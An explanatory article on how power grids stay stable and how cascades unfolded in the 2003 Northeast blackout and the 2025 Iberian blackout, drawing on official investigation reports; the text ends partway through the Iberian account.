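# Power grid cascades from the 2003 Northeast blackout to the 2025 Iberian blackout, and what AI in grid control would change

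## How a power grid is kept stable, and how fast each safeguard acts

On 14 August 2003 a blackout that began in Ohio cut off some 50 million people in the United States and Canada, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). On 28 April 2025 all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. *28 April 2025 Blackout*, a summary by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, describes it as Europe's most severe blackout in over 20 years. Both grids had automatic protection and trained operators, so the questions are how long people had to step in and whether artificial intelligence in grid control would lengthen or shorten that time.

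A power grid connects generators to customers through transmission lines, which run at high voltage so that the same power needs less current and heats the wires less. Operators can't direct power down a chosen line without expensive equipment. Power divides among all the available paths in inverse proportion to their impedance, the opposition each path offers to alternating current. When one line goes out of service, its share of the power therefore moves immediately to the others, even if they lack the capacity to carry it. If the extra flow overloads a second line and disconnects it, the remaining lines must carry even more. A cascade is a sequence of such disconnections, in which each one makes further ones more likely.

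### Frequency: matching supply and demand

Alternating current swings back and forth 60 times a second in North America and 50 times a second in Europe. The wires store next to nothing, so generators have to produce electricity at the instant customers use it. When demand exceeds generation, the spinning rotors of the power plants briefly supply the missing energy, which slows them down and lowers the frequency. Surplus generation speeds the rotors up. Large frequency deviations set off vibrations that can damage turbine blades, which is one reason plants disconnect when the frequency strays too far.

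All the conventional generators in a connected grid turn in step, so the frequency is nearly the same everywhere, and a plant in one part of the grid can help make up for a loss in another. When generation is lost, the inertia of the rotors immediately slows the fall in frequency. Within seconds, speed controls at individual plants raise their output. They typically stop the fall after 5 to 10 seconds and settle the frequency somewhat below normal after 20 to 30. Automatic generation control then brings the frequency back to normal, usually over several minutes. The *Glossary of Terms Used in Reliability Standards* (2008), from NERC, the body that writes North America's grid rules, defines this control as equipment that adjusts generation across an area from a central location.

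If these measures fall short and the frequency drops below a set limit, relays cut off blocks of customers so that the generators still running can supply the rest. This deliberate small blackout, called automatic load shedding, is meant to prevent a total one.

### Voltage: a local problem

Voltage resembles the pressure in a water pipe, and a grid can have the right frequency and the wrong voltage. What mostly governs voltage is reactive power, which takes a little mathematics to define. Voltage and current both rise and fall as sine waves, but their peaks need not coincide. Let V and I be their effective values, φ the angle by which the current lags behind the voltage, and ω the frequency multiplied by 2π. The power at time t is then

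p(t) = P(1 + cos 2ωt) + Q sin 2ωt, where P = VI cos φ and Q = VI sin φ.

The first term averages to P, the active power that turns motors and lights lamps. The second term, which averages to zero, describes energy that moves back and forth between the electric and magnetic fields of the equipment. The peak rate of this exchange, Q, is the reactive power. *Principles for Efficient and Reliable Reactive Power Supply and Consumption* (2005), a staff report of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), uses the analogy of a person crossing a trampoline, with walking as active power and bouncing as reactive power. The bouncing doesn't move the person forward, but they have to stay upright through it to walk.

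Equipment that supplies reactive power raises the voltage around it, and equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers it. Capacitors supply it, while coils absorb it, and so do most motors. A transmission line does both at once. As a long capacitor it supplies reactive power in proportion to the square of its voltage, and as a long coil it absorbs reactive power in proportion to the square of its current:

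net supply = bV² − xI²,

where b and x are constants of the line. Since operators hold the voltage nearly steady, the first term hardly changes. The second follows the load. In a tutorial on the Iberian collapse, Bialek (2026), in *Iberian blackout*, draws the consequence: at low current, typically at night, the line is a net supplier and voltages rise, while at high current it is a net absorber and they drop.

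The two terms cancel when V/I equals √(x/b), which engineers call the line's surge impedance. The line then carries an active power of V² divided by that impedance. EEPower's *An Introduction to Surge Impedance in Long Distance Power Transmission* gives the example of a 500-kilovolt line with a surge impedance of 400 ohms, which balances at 625 megawatts. The line supplies net reactive power below that load and absorbs it above. Because absorption depends on the square of the current, halving the load to about 312 megawatts cuts absorption to a quarter, and the other three quarters of the reactive power the line supplies pushes the voltage up. A "lightly loaded" line can therefore still be delivering hundreds of megawatts.

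Operators generally have to control voltage with reactive power from nearby sources, because heavily loaded lines lose much of the reactive power sent along them. A distant plant can help restore the grid's frequency but may do almost nothing for the voltage at a given substation. A country can therefore have ample reactive capacity in total while one region is short of it.

Voltage that is too low or too high can cause a blackout. When voltage falls, delivering the same power takes more current, the extra current makes the lines absorb more reactive power, and the voltage falls further. FERC lists this loop, called voltage collapse, as a factor in blackouts in France in 1978, Tokyo in 1987 and the western United States in 1996. When voltage rises too high, it can break down insulation and cause electric arcs, so plants disconnect to avoid damage. Operators had long experience with blackouts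 caused by low voltage, but the Iberian blackout was the first in Europe caused by a cascade of rising voltage.

### The devices that hold the voltage

At conventional power plants, the automatic voltage regulator handles most of the voltage control. It measures the voltage at the generator and adjusts the current in the rotor, which changes how much reactive power the generator supplies or absorbs. The adjustment is smooth and continuous, and FERC describes generators' response as almost instantaneous. However, a generator already at its full capability can supply more reactive power only by producing less active power, which is what its owner sells.

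Capacitors and shunt reactors are cheaper but cruder, because each switches in or out as a block. A shunt reactor is a coil that operators connect to the grid to absorb reactive power and lower the voltage, while a capacitor bank supplies reactive power and raises it. A capacitor's output also falls with the square of the voltage, so at 90 per cent of normal voltage it supplies only 81 per cent of its normal reactive power, just when the grid needs more. Transformers with adjustable ratios ("tap changers") correct the voltage passed on to local networks, but engineers build in delays and a band of tolerated error so that the transformers do not keep adjusting back and forth. Some countries switch reactors manually. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) notes that Spanish operators did so, and that this took processing time.

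Wind and solar plants connect to the grid through inverters, electronic converters that can also supply or absorb reactive power if their settings allow it. An inverter set to a fixed power factor does not regulate voltage, because it keeps reactive power in a constant ratio to active power whatever the local voltage.

Load shedding is a poor remedy for high voltage and can make it worse. Customers' equipment absorbs reactive power, and the lines absorb more of it when they carry more current. Disconnecting customers reduces both kinds of absorption, so the voltage rises. Bialek identifies this effect in the Iberian collapse, where automatic load shedding worked as designed against falling frequency but could not stop the blackout.

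### Protection relays

A protection relay measures conditions at a line or plant and, when they cross a set limit, signals a circuit breaker to disconnect it, which is called a trip. Relays protect equipment from damage and isolate faults, such as the short circuit caused by a line touching a tree, before they disturb the rest of the grid. Relays act automatically because a short circuit can do damage well before a person has read an alarm.

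The most common relay on transmission lines is the impedance relay, which divides the measured voltage by the measured current. A short circuit lowers the voltage and raises the current, so a low result indicates a fault, and the lower it is, the closer the fault. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force describes three zones of protection within each relay. The first covers about 80 per cent of the line and trips with no intended delay. The second covers the whole line and a little beyond, with a slight delay so that the relay nearest the fault can act first. The third reaches well past the end of the line and acts more slowly still, as a backup if other equipment fails. The Task Force gives no figures for the delays, but typically a fault in the first zone is cleared within about a tenth of a second, while the second zone waits a few tenths of a second and the third a second or more.

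This method can trip a line that has no fault. Suppose trouble elsewhere doubles the current on a sound line and lowers its voltage by a tenth. Voltage divided by current then falls to 45 per cent of its former value, which may be low enough to enter the third zone. If the condition lasts longer than the delay, the relay trips the line when the grid most needs it. The relay has worked correctly by its own settings, but it protects one piece of equipment using local measurements, which do not show how the trip will affect neighbouring lines.

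### What operators can see

Control room operators use an energy management system, software that collects measurements, raises alarms and sends commands. The measurements come from remote units at substations and power plants, which report voltages, power flows and whether each breaker is open or closed. In 2003, a full round of data collection took from a few seconds to several minutes, depending on the system.

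Measurements cover only part of a grid, and some of them are wrong. A state estimator therefore fits the available measurements to a mathematical model of the network and calculates the voltage at every connection point and the flow on every line. If a line is out of service but the model still includes it, the measured and calculated flows disagree, and the estimator may give a poor solution or none.

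Contingency analysis starts from that estimate and calculates what would happen if a given line or plant were lost next. It is the only one of these tools that predicts problems, so it can warn operators while every reading is still normal, whereas an alarm sounds after a limit has been crossed. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force found that in 2003 many control areas (territories where one operator balances supply and demand) did not run it in real time. The Midwest Independent System Operator, which oversaw reliability across 37 control areas, normally ran its state estimator every 5 minutes. FirstEnergy, the Ohio utility on whose lines the 2003 blackout began, ran its own every 30 minutes, and its staff ran contingency analysis by hand when they had questions about the state of the system.

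### N-1 security and the 30-minute rule

Because any line or generator may fail at any time, operators are supposed to run the grid so that it would stay within its limits after losing any single element, even the most important one. This is called N-1 security, meaning N elements minus one.

Suppose two identical lines feed a city, and each can safely carry 1,000 megawatts in an emergency. If each carries 700, no limit is broken and no alarm sounds, but the grid is insecure because losing either line would put 1,400 megawatts on the other. To be secure, the two lines together may carry only 1,000 megawatts, half of what they could physically deliver. If one line then trips, the other can carry the full 1,000. But one more failure would leave the city with neither line, so the operators must prepare for it, perhaps by starting generators inside the city or, as a last resort, by shedding load.

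The North American rule in force in 2003 set a time limit for this second step. Operators had to identify the new worst contingency immediately and restore the grid to a secure state as soon as practical, within 30 minutes at most. Some places prepared for the loss of two elements at once, such as dense cities or areas where two lines shared towers and one lightning strike could take out both. NERC, which set the rule, was then a voluntary organisation that relied on peer pressure and had no legal power to punish a breach. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's first recommendation was to make such standards mandatory, with penalties.

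The 30-minute limit assumes that failures are mostly independent and rare, so that a second seldom occurs before operators have dealt with the first. It offers much less protection when the first failure helps cause the second, and the Task Force warned that several failures in one area are likely to be connected. The limit also assumes that operators know about the first failure. FirstEnergy normally produced a state estimate only every 30 minutes, so unless someone requested a new one, the limit could nearly expire before the next estimate appeared.

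### How fast each safeguard acts

NERC sorts its requirements by how much time people have to act. Its *Time Horizons* (2010) defines real-time operations as actions required within one hour, and sets higher sanctions for breaches that leave no time for mitigation. Automatic devices act much faster. Figures marked "usual practice" in the table are typical engineering values, and individual settings vary.

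| Safeguard | Typical time | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Protection relays with their circuit breakers | Under 0.1 second for a nearby fault, up to a few seconds for backup zones | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force for the order of the zones; usual practice for the figures |
| Automatic voltage regulators | Fractions of a second to a few seconds | FERC for the near-instant response; usual practice for the range |
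| Speed controls at power plants | Seconds to about 30 seconds | Usual practice |
| Automatic load shedding | Within about a second of crossing the frequency limit | Usual practice |
| Central automatic generation control | Tens of seconds to about 10 minutes | NERC for the function; usual practice for the figures |
| Operators restoring N-1 security | Minutes, with a limit of 30 in the 2003 rule | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force |
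| Planning of daily and seasonal operation | Hours ahead to a season ahead | U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force for hour-ahead studies; NERC for the seasonal limit |
| Long-term planning of lines and plants | One year or longer | NERC |

The operators' half hour is 18,000 times as long as a relay's tenth of a second. This gap is harmless in ordinary faults, because the fast devices contain the fault and leave the grid weakened but steady, giving people time to repair it. Once trips begin to cause further trips, the failure spreads at the speed of the relays. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that human intervention cannot stop a cascade after it has started. Operators therefore have to act beforehand, while the grid is still steady.

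## The 2003 blackout: operators who did not know their alarms had failed

For most of the afternoon of 14 August 2003, FirstEnergy's grid in northern Ohio was stable enough for its operators to have saved it, but they did not try because they did not know it was in danger. Their alarm program had stopped working at 14:14, 51 minutes before the first of their main lines failed, and the control room had no way to detect that it had stopped.

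The day was hot and demand was high, though not a record. At 15:00 FirstEnergy's customers were drawing about 12,080 megawatts, a fifth of it imported. Two generating units near Cleveland were already out of service when a third, the 597-megawatt Eastlake 5, tripped at 13:31. Its controls had raised the rotor current to counter falling voltage, and its overheating protection then disconnected it. Replacement power had to come from further away, which put more load on the lines into Cleveland. NERC's *Technical Analysis of the August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) describes this loss as electrically significant but not a cause of the blackout. FirstEnergy's grid was still N-1 secure at 15:05, but not after the next failure. Simulations suggest it would have stayed secure after that failure if Eastlake 5 had been running.

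### A stalled program and its backup

FirstEnergy's energy management system delivered its last valid alarm at about 14:14. The alarm program had started processing an event and never finished. New data piled up behind that event until they overflowed their allotted memory. Within ten minutes, several remote terminals in substations had also failed, and FirstEnergy attributed those failures to a similar backlog.

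At 14:41 the server running the alarm program failed, and the system automatically moved all the software to a spare server. The alarm program was still stalled after the move, and at 14:54 the spare failed too. A spare server protects against hardware failure, but this fault was in the state of the program, so it moved with the program.

With both servers down, screens that normally refreshed every one to three seconds took up to 59 seconds to refresh. The pens on the control room's paper charts drew straight lines at the last value they had received, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed.

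Each server failure sent an automatic page to FirstEnergy's computer staff, who finished restarting the first server at 15:08. Their diagnostics showed that the machine and all the expected processes were running, so they believed they had fixed the problem. But the alarm program, though running, was still frozen. The staff did not ask the operators whether alarms were arriving again, and NERC found no indication that they had told the control room about the failure. At 15:42, an operator told the computer staff that the alarms were not working.

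The staff had done a "warm" reboot, which restarts one machine, but clearing the fault required a "cold" reboot, which shuts down and restarts the whole system. They discussed a cold reboot with the operators after 15:42 but decided against it because the grid already looked precarious and the operators would have lost even more of their displays during it. A cold reboot early the next morning cleared the fault.

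The coding error took about eight weeks to find. The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* describes how staff of GE Energy, which made the software, searched roughly a million lines of alarm-processing code with FirstEnergy and outside consultants. They reproduced the failure in a laboratory only after adding delays to slow the system down. The error was a race condition, a fault that appears only when two processes act in a particular order or at the same moment. Two processes shared data that only one should have been able to change at a time, but a mistake in the code let both write to it at once during a window of milliseconds. The corrupted data sent the alarm program into an endless loop.

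GE Energy's Mike Unum told The Register that the software had run for more than three million hours in total without the bug appearing, and he doubted that more testing would have revealed it. Peter Neumann, a computer scientist at SRI International, argued that makers of critical systems were ignoring a large body of research on how to build robust software. Unum may well be right about this bug, since a fault that occurs only when events coincide within milliseconds can escape almost any test. But a routine check that the alarm program was still completing its work would have exposed the failure, whatever its cause. FirstEnergy had reason to want such a check, because its alarms had failed several times before, though never in this way. GE Energy later sent a correction to more than 100 utilities.

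### Why silence looked like safety

Alarms alert operators to changes, such as a breaker opening or a voltage crossing its limit. Silence can therefore mean either that nothing is wrong or that the alarm system has failed, and FirstEnergy had nothing to show its operators which. NERC points out that the silence was a clue, because on a typical day scores of routine alarms would have arrived in the 90 minutes or so before anyone became suspicious. But people rarely notice missing routine messages, particularly when they are busy.

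The rest of the energy management system kept collecting accurate measurements. An operator who knew the alarms had failed could have checked the displays by hand and found the open breakers, and NERC judged that such an operator would have been only partly handicapped. FirstEnergy's operators had no reason to check, and they lacked the wall map that many control rooms had to show which lines were in service. They never consulted contingency analysis that day. FirstEnergy ran it manually because the automatic version had caused problems since 1995.

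The accurate data also went out, as usual, to FirstEnergy's neighbours, including American Electric Power (AEP), the utility that owned the other end of several of its lines, and the Midwest Independent System Operator (MISO), FirstEnergy's regional coordinator. Their control rooms therefore had better information about FirstEnergy's grid than its own operators were using, and they began calling FirstEnergy.

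The first such call concerned the Star-South Canton line, which AEP and FirstEnergy shared. At 14:27 the line short-circuited to ground, tripped and automatically reconnected. AEP received an alarm from its own end and called FirstEnergy at 14:32, but the operator there had seen nothing. FirstEnergy's staff discussed the call at 14:51 but did not pursue it. AEP called again at 15:19, this time with confirmation from the substation. The FirstEnergy operator answered that there had been no alarms, so there was no problem. A minute later AEP decided to treat its record of the trip as spurious. FirstEnergy's denials may have helped persuade AEP's operators, in which case the alarm failure had misled them too.

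From 15:35 the calls came faster. Operators at two power plants reported voltage spikes, and staff at a FirstEnergy control centre in Pennsylvania asked why its fault recorders had gone off. The Ohio operators began to suspect a problem, but thought it was in the local distribution wires or on another company's grid. At 15:36 MISO warned them that one line would overload if another, Hanna-Juniper, failed. Neither MISO nor the operators knew that Hanna-Juniper had failed four minutes earlier.

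At 15:42 a FirstEnergy operator told the computer staff, "I think we've got something seriously sick." This is the first evidence that anyone in the control room doubted the computers. A tree-trimming crew rang at 15:45 to report seeing a line strike a tree, but it named the wrong line, and the operator could see power still flowing on the one it named. At 15:56 PJM, the grid operator and regional coordinator to the east, told FirstEnergy that its Sammis-Star line was above its emergency limit. FirstEnergy could not confirm this, partly because it was using a limit about a fifth higher than the one its neighbours had on file. One operator concluded that AEP must have lost some major equipment, and FirstEnergy never declared an emergency.

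The operators had reason to doubt the first call, since a momentary trip does no lasting harm and faulty records are common. By 15:40, though, plants, neighbours and other FirstEnergy offices had all reported disturbances. Together those reports were much stronger evidence than any one of them, but nobody combined them. The operator responsible for voltage sat across the hall from those responsible for the lines, and each kept a separate handwritten log. Operators also did not brief each other systematically at shift changes. They had learned on the job, which had prepared them for ordinary days, and none had practised a major emergency on a simulator.

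### The regional coordinator's own blind spot

MISO should have provided a second check. But at about 12:15, the state estimator that fed its contingency analysis produced a solution with a large error because the model still showed a failed Indiana line in service. An analyst corrected the model and had good results by 13:07. To investigate the problem, he had switched off the setting that ran the estimator automatically every five minutes, and he forgot to switch it back on before going to lunch.

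The analyst or a colleague discovered the omission at about 14:40, but the estimator still could not solve. Another line, Stuart-Atlanta in southern Ohio, had tripped on a tree at 14:02. The line was in PJM's territory, and MISO did not receive its status automatically. An engineer at MISO identified it as the likely cause, but an operator mistakenly said that the line was in service. The engineer spent another 20 minutes trying to make the model work on that assumption. MISO telephoned PJM at about 15:29, learned that the line was out, and had a working contingency analysis at 15:41. The tools returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade began.

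The loss of the Stuart-Atlanta line mattered only because a database did not record it, which disabled the analysis of a different part of the grid. The loss had no significant effect on power flows in FirstEnergy's area.

MISO had a second tool, which watched selected groups of lines, but it took its outage data from a shared database that owners could update up to 24 hours late. According to NERC, with current data the tool would have shown by 15:10, 22 minutes before Hanna-Juniper failed, that losing that line would overload a neighbouring one. MISO also received the signals from the breakers on FirstEnergy's first failed line, but its software listed them as changes in breaker status, not as the loss of a line. Its staff learned that the line had failed when they read the log that evening.

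### Three lines lost to trees

While these tools were not working, FirstEnergy lost three of the 345-kilovolt lines that carried power north towards Cleveland and Akron. Each touched a tree, short-circuited to ground and stayed out of service.

| Line | Time of final trip | Load as a share of the emergency rating | Where the power went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harding-Chamberlin | 15:05:41 | 44 per cent | Mostly to Hanna-Juniper, some to smaller lines |
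| Hanna-Juniper | 15:32:03 | 88 per cent | Mostly to Star-Juniper, which raised the load on Star-South Canton as well |
| Star-South Canton | 15:41:35 | 93 per cent | To the smaller lines around Akron and to Sammis-Star |

None of the three lines was carrying more than its emergency rating. Harding-Chamberlin hit a tree because the tree was too tall. Lines sag as they heat up under load, and there was little wind that afternoon to cool them, but at 44 per cent of its rating Harding-Chamberlin could not have sagged far enough to explain the contact. The wire hung 46 feet 7 inches above the ground where it struck the tree. Investigators measured 42 feet of felled tree there, although someone had already removed part of it.

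FirstEnergy flew over its lines twice a year and cleared vegetation on a five-year cycle, which was normal for the industry. A crew was clearing trees three spans away when the Hanna-Juniper line struck one. Notes from the spring 2003 flights recorded fewer problems than those from earlier years, which suggests that observers in an aircraft could not judge the gap between a treetop and a wire. NERC had no vegetation standard that FirstEnergy could have violated.

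After Harding-Chamberlin failed, the loss of either Hanna-Juniper or the Perry nuclear plant would have pushed at least one other line past its emergency limit. The rules gave FirstEnergy 30 minutes to correct this vulnerability, but Hanna-Juniper failed after 26. NERC considered it extremely unlikely that three such lines would fail at random within half an hour in calm weather if the land beneath them was properly cleared. These failures were linked because the same neglect had left trees under all three lines, and each loss pushed more current through the remaining lines.

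AEP did notice that Star-South Canton was overloading, and at 15:35 it asked PJM for transmission loading relief, a procedure that cut scheduled power sales across a region. The procedure usually took 30 to 60 minutes to have an effect. Most requests were for 25 to 50 megawatts, but AEP wanted 350, and the two control rooms were still discussing the figure when the line tripped for good. Later analysis showed that cutting sales elsewhere would barely have relieved the line, because it was mainly carrying power for local customers, including power to replace the output of Eastlake 5. Relieving the overload would have required cutting off customers around Cleveland.

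Telephone transcripts in NERC's analysis show that even the better-informed control rooms were ill-prepared. PJM's operator had to ask AEP's what a blue highlight on PJM's own screen meant. He was reading calculated line flows that lagged behind events, while AEP's operator watched lines open one after another. When PJM called MISO at about 15:55, each told the other of a lost line. Neither proposed a response, and the investigators remarked on an "eerie lack of urgency".

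### From local overload to the last line

A denser 138-kilovolt network beneath the 345-kilovolt one served Akron and Cleveland. As the large lines failed, their power moved onto these smaller ones, which overheated and sagged into trees or into other wires strung below them. The first tripped at 15:39, and 16 had tripped by 16:09. At 15:59 a faulty circuit breaker at a substation in West Akron disconnected five at once. Customers in and around Akron with a demand of about 600 megawatts lost power as these lines failed, and some factories disconnected themselves because the voltage was too low for their equipment.

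Both official investigations concluded that the blackout was not a voltage collapse, the self-reinforcing fall described above, though the low voltage led some commentators to call it one. Northern Ohio was short of reactive power, but voltage there settled at a new, lower level after each of the early losses. The lines that started the trouble tripped because of trees, and those that followed tripped because of overload.

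The 138-kilovolt Dale-West Canton line carried 160 to 180 per cent of its normal rating for about 20 minutes. It sagged into a tree and tripped at 16:05:55. Its load moved back to the 345-kilovolt network and onto Sammis-Star, the last large line from the south-east into northern Ohio. Sammis-Star tripped at 16:05:57.

The line was carrying 130 per cent of its emergency rating at a depressed voltage, and reactive power along it was almost ten times what it had been earlier in the day. No tree had touched it, and there was no short circuit nearby. But the low voltage and high current brought the impedance relay's reading inside its third zone, the long-reaching backup setting. Engineers had set that zone to detect a fault beyond a transformer at the far end of the line, in case the breaker there failed to open. The relay could no longer distinguish such a fault from an extreme load, so it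 disconnected the line, as its settings required.

The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of load in the Cleveland-Akron area before 16:05:57 could have averted the blackout, which eventually cut off about 40 times as much. It calculated that the 1,500-megawatt cut would have reduced the load on the Sammis-Star line from 120 to 101 per cent of FirstEnergy's rating for the line and raised the voltage at the Star substation from 90.8 to 95.9 per cent of normal.

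Acting earlier would have required less load shedding. The Task Force also modelled cuts of 500 and 1,000 megawatts before the Star-South Canton line failed at 15:41. It found that shedding load at that stage would have kept Sammis-Star in service later, even if the damaged Star-South Canton line had still tripped.

These findings cover how the grid would have responded to the cuts, but leave open whether FirstEnergy could have made them. The company had no automatic system for shedding load when voltage fell, and its operators could open few of the breakers serving customers from the control room. Its plan for disconnecting customers was for generation shortages and relied largely on sending staff out to switch off groups of customers in turn. An operator who understood the danger at 15:45 would have had 20 minutes to disconnect about an eighth of the company's load, largely by telephone.

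### Seven minutes

For three minutes after Sammis-Star tripped, the failure still spread fairly slowly. Lines in Ohio kept tripping, but each time the remaining lines took up the power. Then two more 345-kilovolt lines failed, at 16:08:59 and 16:09:06, and cut the routes into northern Ohio from the south and west. Cleveland and Toledo had to draw much more of their power through Michigan, and the flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area jumped from 200 to 2,300 megawatts.

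Impedance relays drove much of this spread. Between 16:06:01 and 16:10:39, relays tripped another 13 important lines, all operating as set, on third-zone settings or on second-zone settings that reached just as far. In Michigan, some of the second-zone settings extended more than 200 per cent beyond the line they protected and had no deliberate delay.

The Task Force estimated that without those trips, the overloaded lines might have stayed in service for as long as 20 or 30 minutes before sagging into something, as Dale-West Canton had. The grid might then have taken between 15 minutes and an hour to deteriorate, giving people a chance to recognise the problem and shed load. The Task Force was certain that the relays had greatly widened and accelerated the cascade, but not that they had caused it. Its estimate of the extra time is less certain because it depends on wind, loading and the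 height of whatever lay beneath each span. The extra time would also have helped only if people had used it, and few had used the previous hour well.

At 16:10:36 the lines across Michigan began to trip, and within two seconds Detroit had lost its connections to the west. At 16:10:38.6 the last 345-kilovolt line running east from Cleveland, along the southern shore of Lake Erie, also tripped, leaving Detroit, Toledo and Cleveland with only one major connection to the rest of the eastern grid, through Ontario. The power that had reached them from the west and south now flowed anticlockwise around the lake, through Pennsylvania, New Jersey, New York and Ontario. The flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from about 300 megawatts to 3,700 in roughly a second.

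The power flow reversed almost as quickly. The lines between Detroit and Toledo tripped, which cut off Toledo and Cleveland and left Detroit with more generation than it needed. By 16:10:40, 2,100 megawatts were flowing from Michigan back into Ontario, a change of 5,800 megawatts. Generators around Lake Erie could not stay synchronized during these swings, and some disconnected within a fraction of a second.

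The surge also lowered voltage and raised current on the long lines between Pennsylvania and New York. This time the measurements fell into the relays' first zone, so the relays tripped the lines without delay. The last major link between New Jersey and New York opened at 16:10:45. New York, New England, most of Ontario and eastern Michigan now formed a separate grid. Much of it had been importing power, so it had too little generation to supply its customers.

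As frequency fell, automatic load shedding cut off 10,648 megawatts in New York State and 7,800 in Ontario. The utility serving New York City lost over 40 per cent of its load within seconds. This was not enough for most of the area, because power plants were disconnecting at the same time and the shortage kept growing. Some plants had settings that disconnected them before load shedding had finished. The separated region broke into smaller pieces, most of which lost power, while most of New England and part of western New York kept theirs.

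By 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down. Only about 6 per cent of them shut down before the surge around the lake began. Some 84 per cent tripped after the region had broken up, so the loss of generators was mostly a result of the cascade, although it then caused the divided grid to black out. Investigators could not explain all of these shutdowns, because the owners of 40 per cent of the units supplied no useful information on why they had tripped.

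### Losses and restoration

The blackout cut power to roughly 50 million people in eight US states and Ontario. The two official investigations differ on its size and length. The Task Force put the lost load at 61,800 megawatts and reported that parts of the United States waited four days for power, while parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. NERC reported a loss of more than 70,000 megawatts, with most customers getting power back within hours, the slowest areas in the United States waiting two days, and Ontario having rotating blackouts for up to two weeks. Estimates of the cost in the United States ranged from $4 billion to $10 billion, and Canada lost 18.9 million hours of work.

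Restoration began from the part of western New York that had kept power. Large hydroelectric plants at Niagara and on the St. Lawrence River were still supplying about 5,700 megawatts of demand there, which gave operators in New York and Ontario a working grid to reconnect to.

### What counts as a cause

NERC named nine causes, all in place before the Sammis-Star line tripped. Five explain why FirstEnergy's operators knew so little. The company had no way to detect an alarm failure, and its computer staff did not tell the operators about one or fully test the system after restarting it. The control room also had no backup overview display and no regular contingency analysis. The sixth was the failure to manage trees. The last three concern the regional coordinators: MISO relied on outage data that were not up to date, its state estimator lacked the status of important lines, and MISO and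 PJM had no effective procedure for handling a danger that one saw in the other's territory.

NERC deliberately left the alarm processor's failure off the list of causes. It held that the causes lay in what people and organisations had decided, done or failed to do, and that "blaming a tree for contacting a line serves no useful purpose". The timing supports this view of the alarms. For the first 40 minutes after 14:14, even the computer staff had no way of knowing about the failure, but FirstEnergy lost none of the three lines for good in that time. If the staff had called the control room when the second server failed at 14:54, the operators would have known they had no working alarms 11 minutes before the Harding-Chamberlin line tripped.

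The exclusion does not follow from NERC's test, however. To count as a cause, a deficiency had to be necessary for the blackout and, together with the others, sufficient. The stalled program seems to meet that test as well as anything on the list, since with working alarms the operators would very probably have seen the first line trip. The real difference is that FirstEnergy and the coordinators could have corrected the nine listed causes in advance, whereas nobody knew the bug existed. Limiting the list to correctable problems is a sensible way to decide what to fix, because the next alarm failure would probably have come from a different bug. But it means that none of the nine causes concerns how the software was designed or tested, which was Neumann's complaint.

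The investigations also disagreed about how much poor communication in the control room mattered. The Task Force called the operators' failure to share information the most critical reason they were slow to piece the clues together. NERC classed poor communication there as only a contributing factor, reasoning that better communication would not have prevented the blackout. That is hard to reconcile with the record of calls. By 15:36 FirstEnergy's staff had heard from AEP, MISO, two power plants and another of the company's own control centres. If the operators had shared what they had heard, they might have questioned their screens before the third line failed.

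## The 2025 Iberian blackout: a cascade of rising voltage

The first major trip in Spain came at 12:32:57 on 28 April 2025, and the country lost its alternating-current lines to France 24 seconds later. In Ohio in 2003, an hour passed between the loss of the first main line and the start of the uncontrolled cascade. Spain's operators, unlike FirstEnergy's, knew their grid was unsettled. They had spent the morning switching lines and shunt reactors by hand, more than 100 times according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), and some of that switching helped to raise the voltage.

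Most of what is known comes from ENTSO-E's 49-member Expert Panel, drawn from grid operators, regional coordination centres and regulators. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* summarises the panel's 472-page final report of March 2026. The day was mild and sunny, with wind and solar output normal for the season. Spanish demand was about 25,000 megawatts, and Spain was exporting about 5,000 more. Voltage on the 400-kilovolt grid had been growing more variable since about 09:00.

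Few large conventional plants were running. EPRI, a US research institute, found that the number of plants scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of any day in 2025. One generator had dropped out the night before, and no other took its place. Two of Spain's largest utilities, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for EPRI's review, and both have an interest in drawing attention to the scheduling decisions of Red Eléctrica, Spain's transmission grid operator.

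### How calming the oscillations raised the voltage

Generators linked by long lines behave somewhat like weights linked by springs. A disturbance can start one group of generators swinging against another, and power surges back and forth between them. If the swings grow large enough, the groups fall out of step and the lines between them trip.

Two such oscillations occurred in the half hour before the blackout. From 12:03 to 12:08, the Iberian grid oscillated at 0.63 hertz, or one swing every 1.6 seconds. The panel traced this to unstable power converters in one area of southern Spain. From 12:19 to 12:22, whole regions of the European grid swung against each other more slowly, at 0.2 hertz, or one swing every five seconds.

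Operators in Spain and France responded under a protocol they had agreed in advance. They reconnected lines inside Spain, reduced exports and changed the control mode of the direct-current link to France. Reconnecting a line lowers the impedance between generators, which couples them more strongly. Reducing exports lowers the power flowing along the long route to the rest of Europe.

Both measures also raise voltage. A line's net supply of reactive power is bV² − xI², as explained earlier. Suppose one line is carrying current I, and an operator reconnects an identical line beside it. Each then carries half the current, and together they supply

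2(bV² − x(I/2)²) = 2bV² − xI²/2.

The reactive power that the lines supply has doubled, and the amount they absorb has halved. Cutting exports reduces I, which lowers absorption again.

The operators' use of shunt reactors added to the problem. Voltage dipped during the oscillations, so the operators disconnected reactors to support it. Some of those reactors were still off when voltage later rose. According to ENTSO-E, about 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in service at 12:32.

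ENTSO-E considers that the measures damped the oscillations. EPRI disagrees, partly because its estimates of damping, the rate at which swings die away, were close to zero during the oscillations. That is weak evidence, since an oscillation that persists has little damping by definition. EPRI's observation that oscillations kept returning through the morning is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the operators reduced the oscillations without removing their source. EPRI also asks why the operators did not start hydroelectric plants, which other grids often use to damp oscillations. In its public report, Red Eléctrica discussed only gas-fired plants, which take too long to start.

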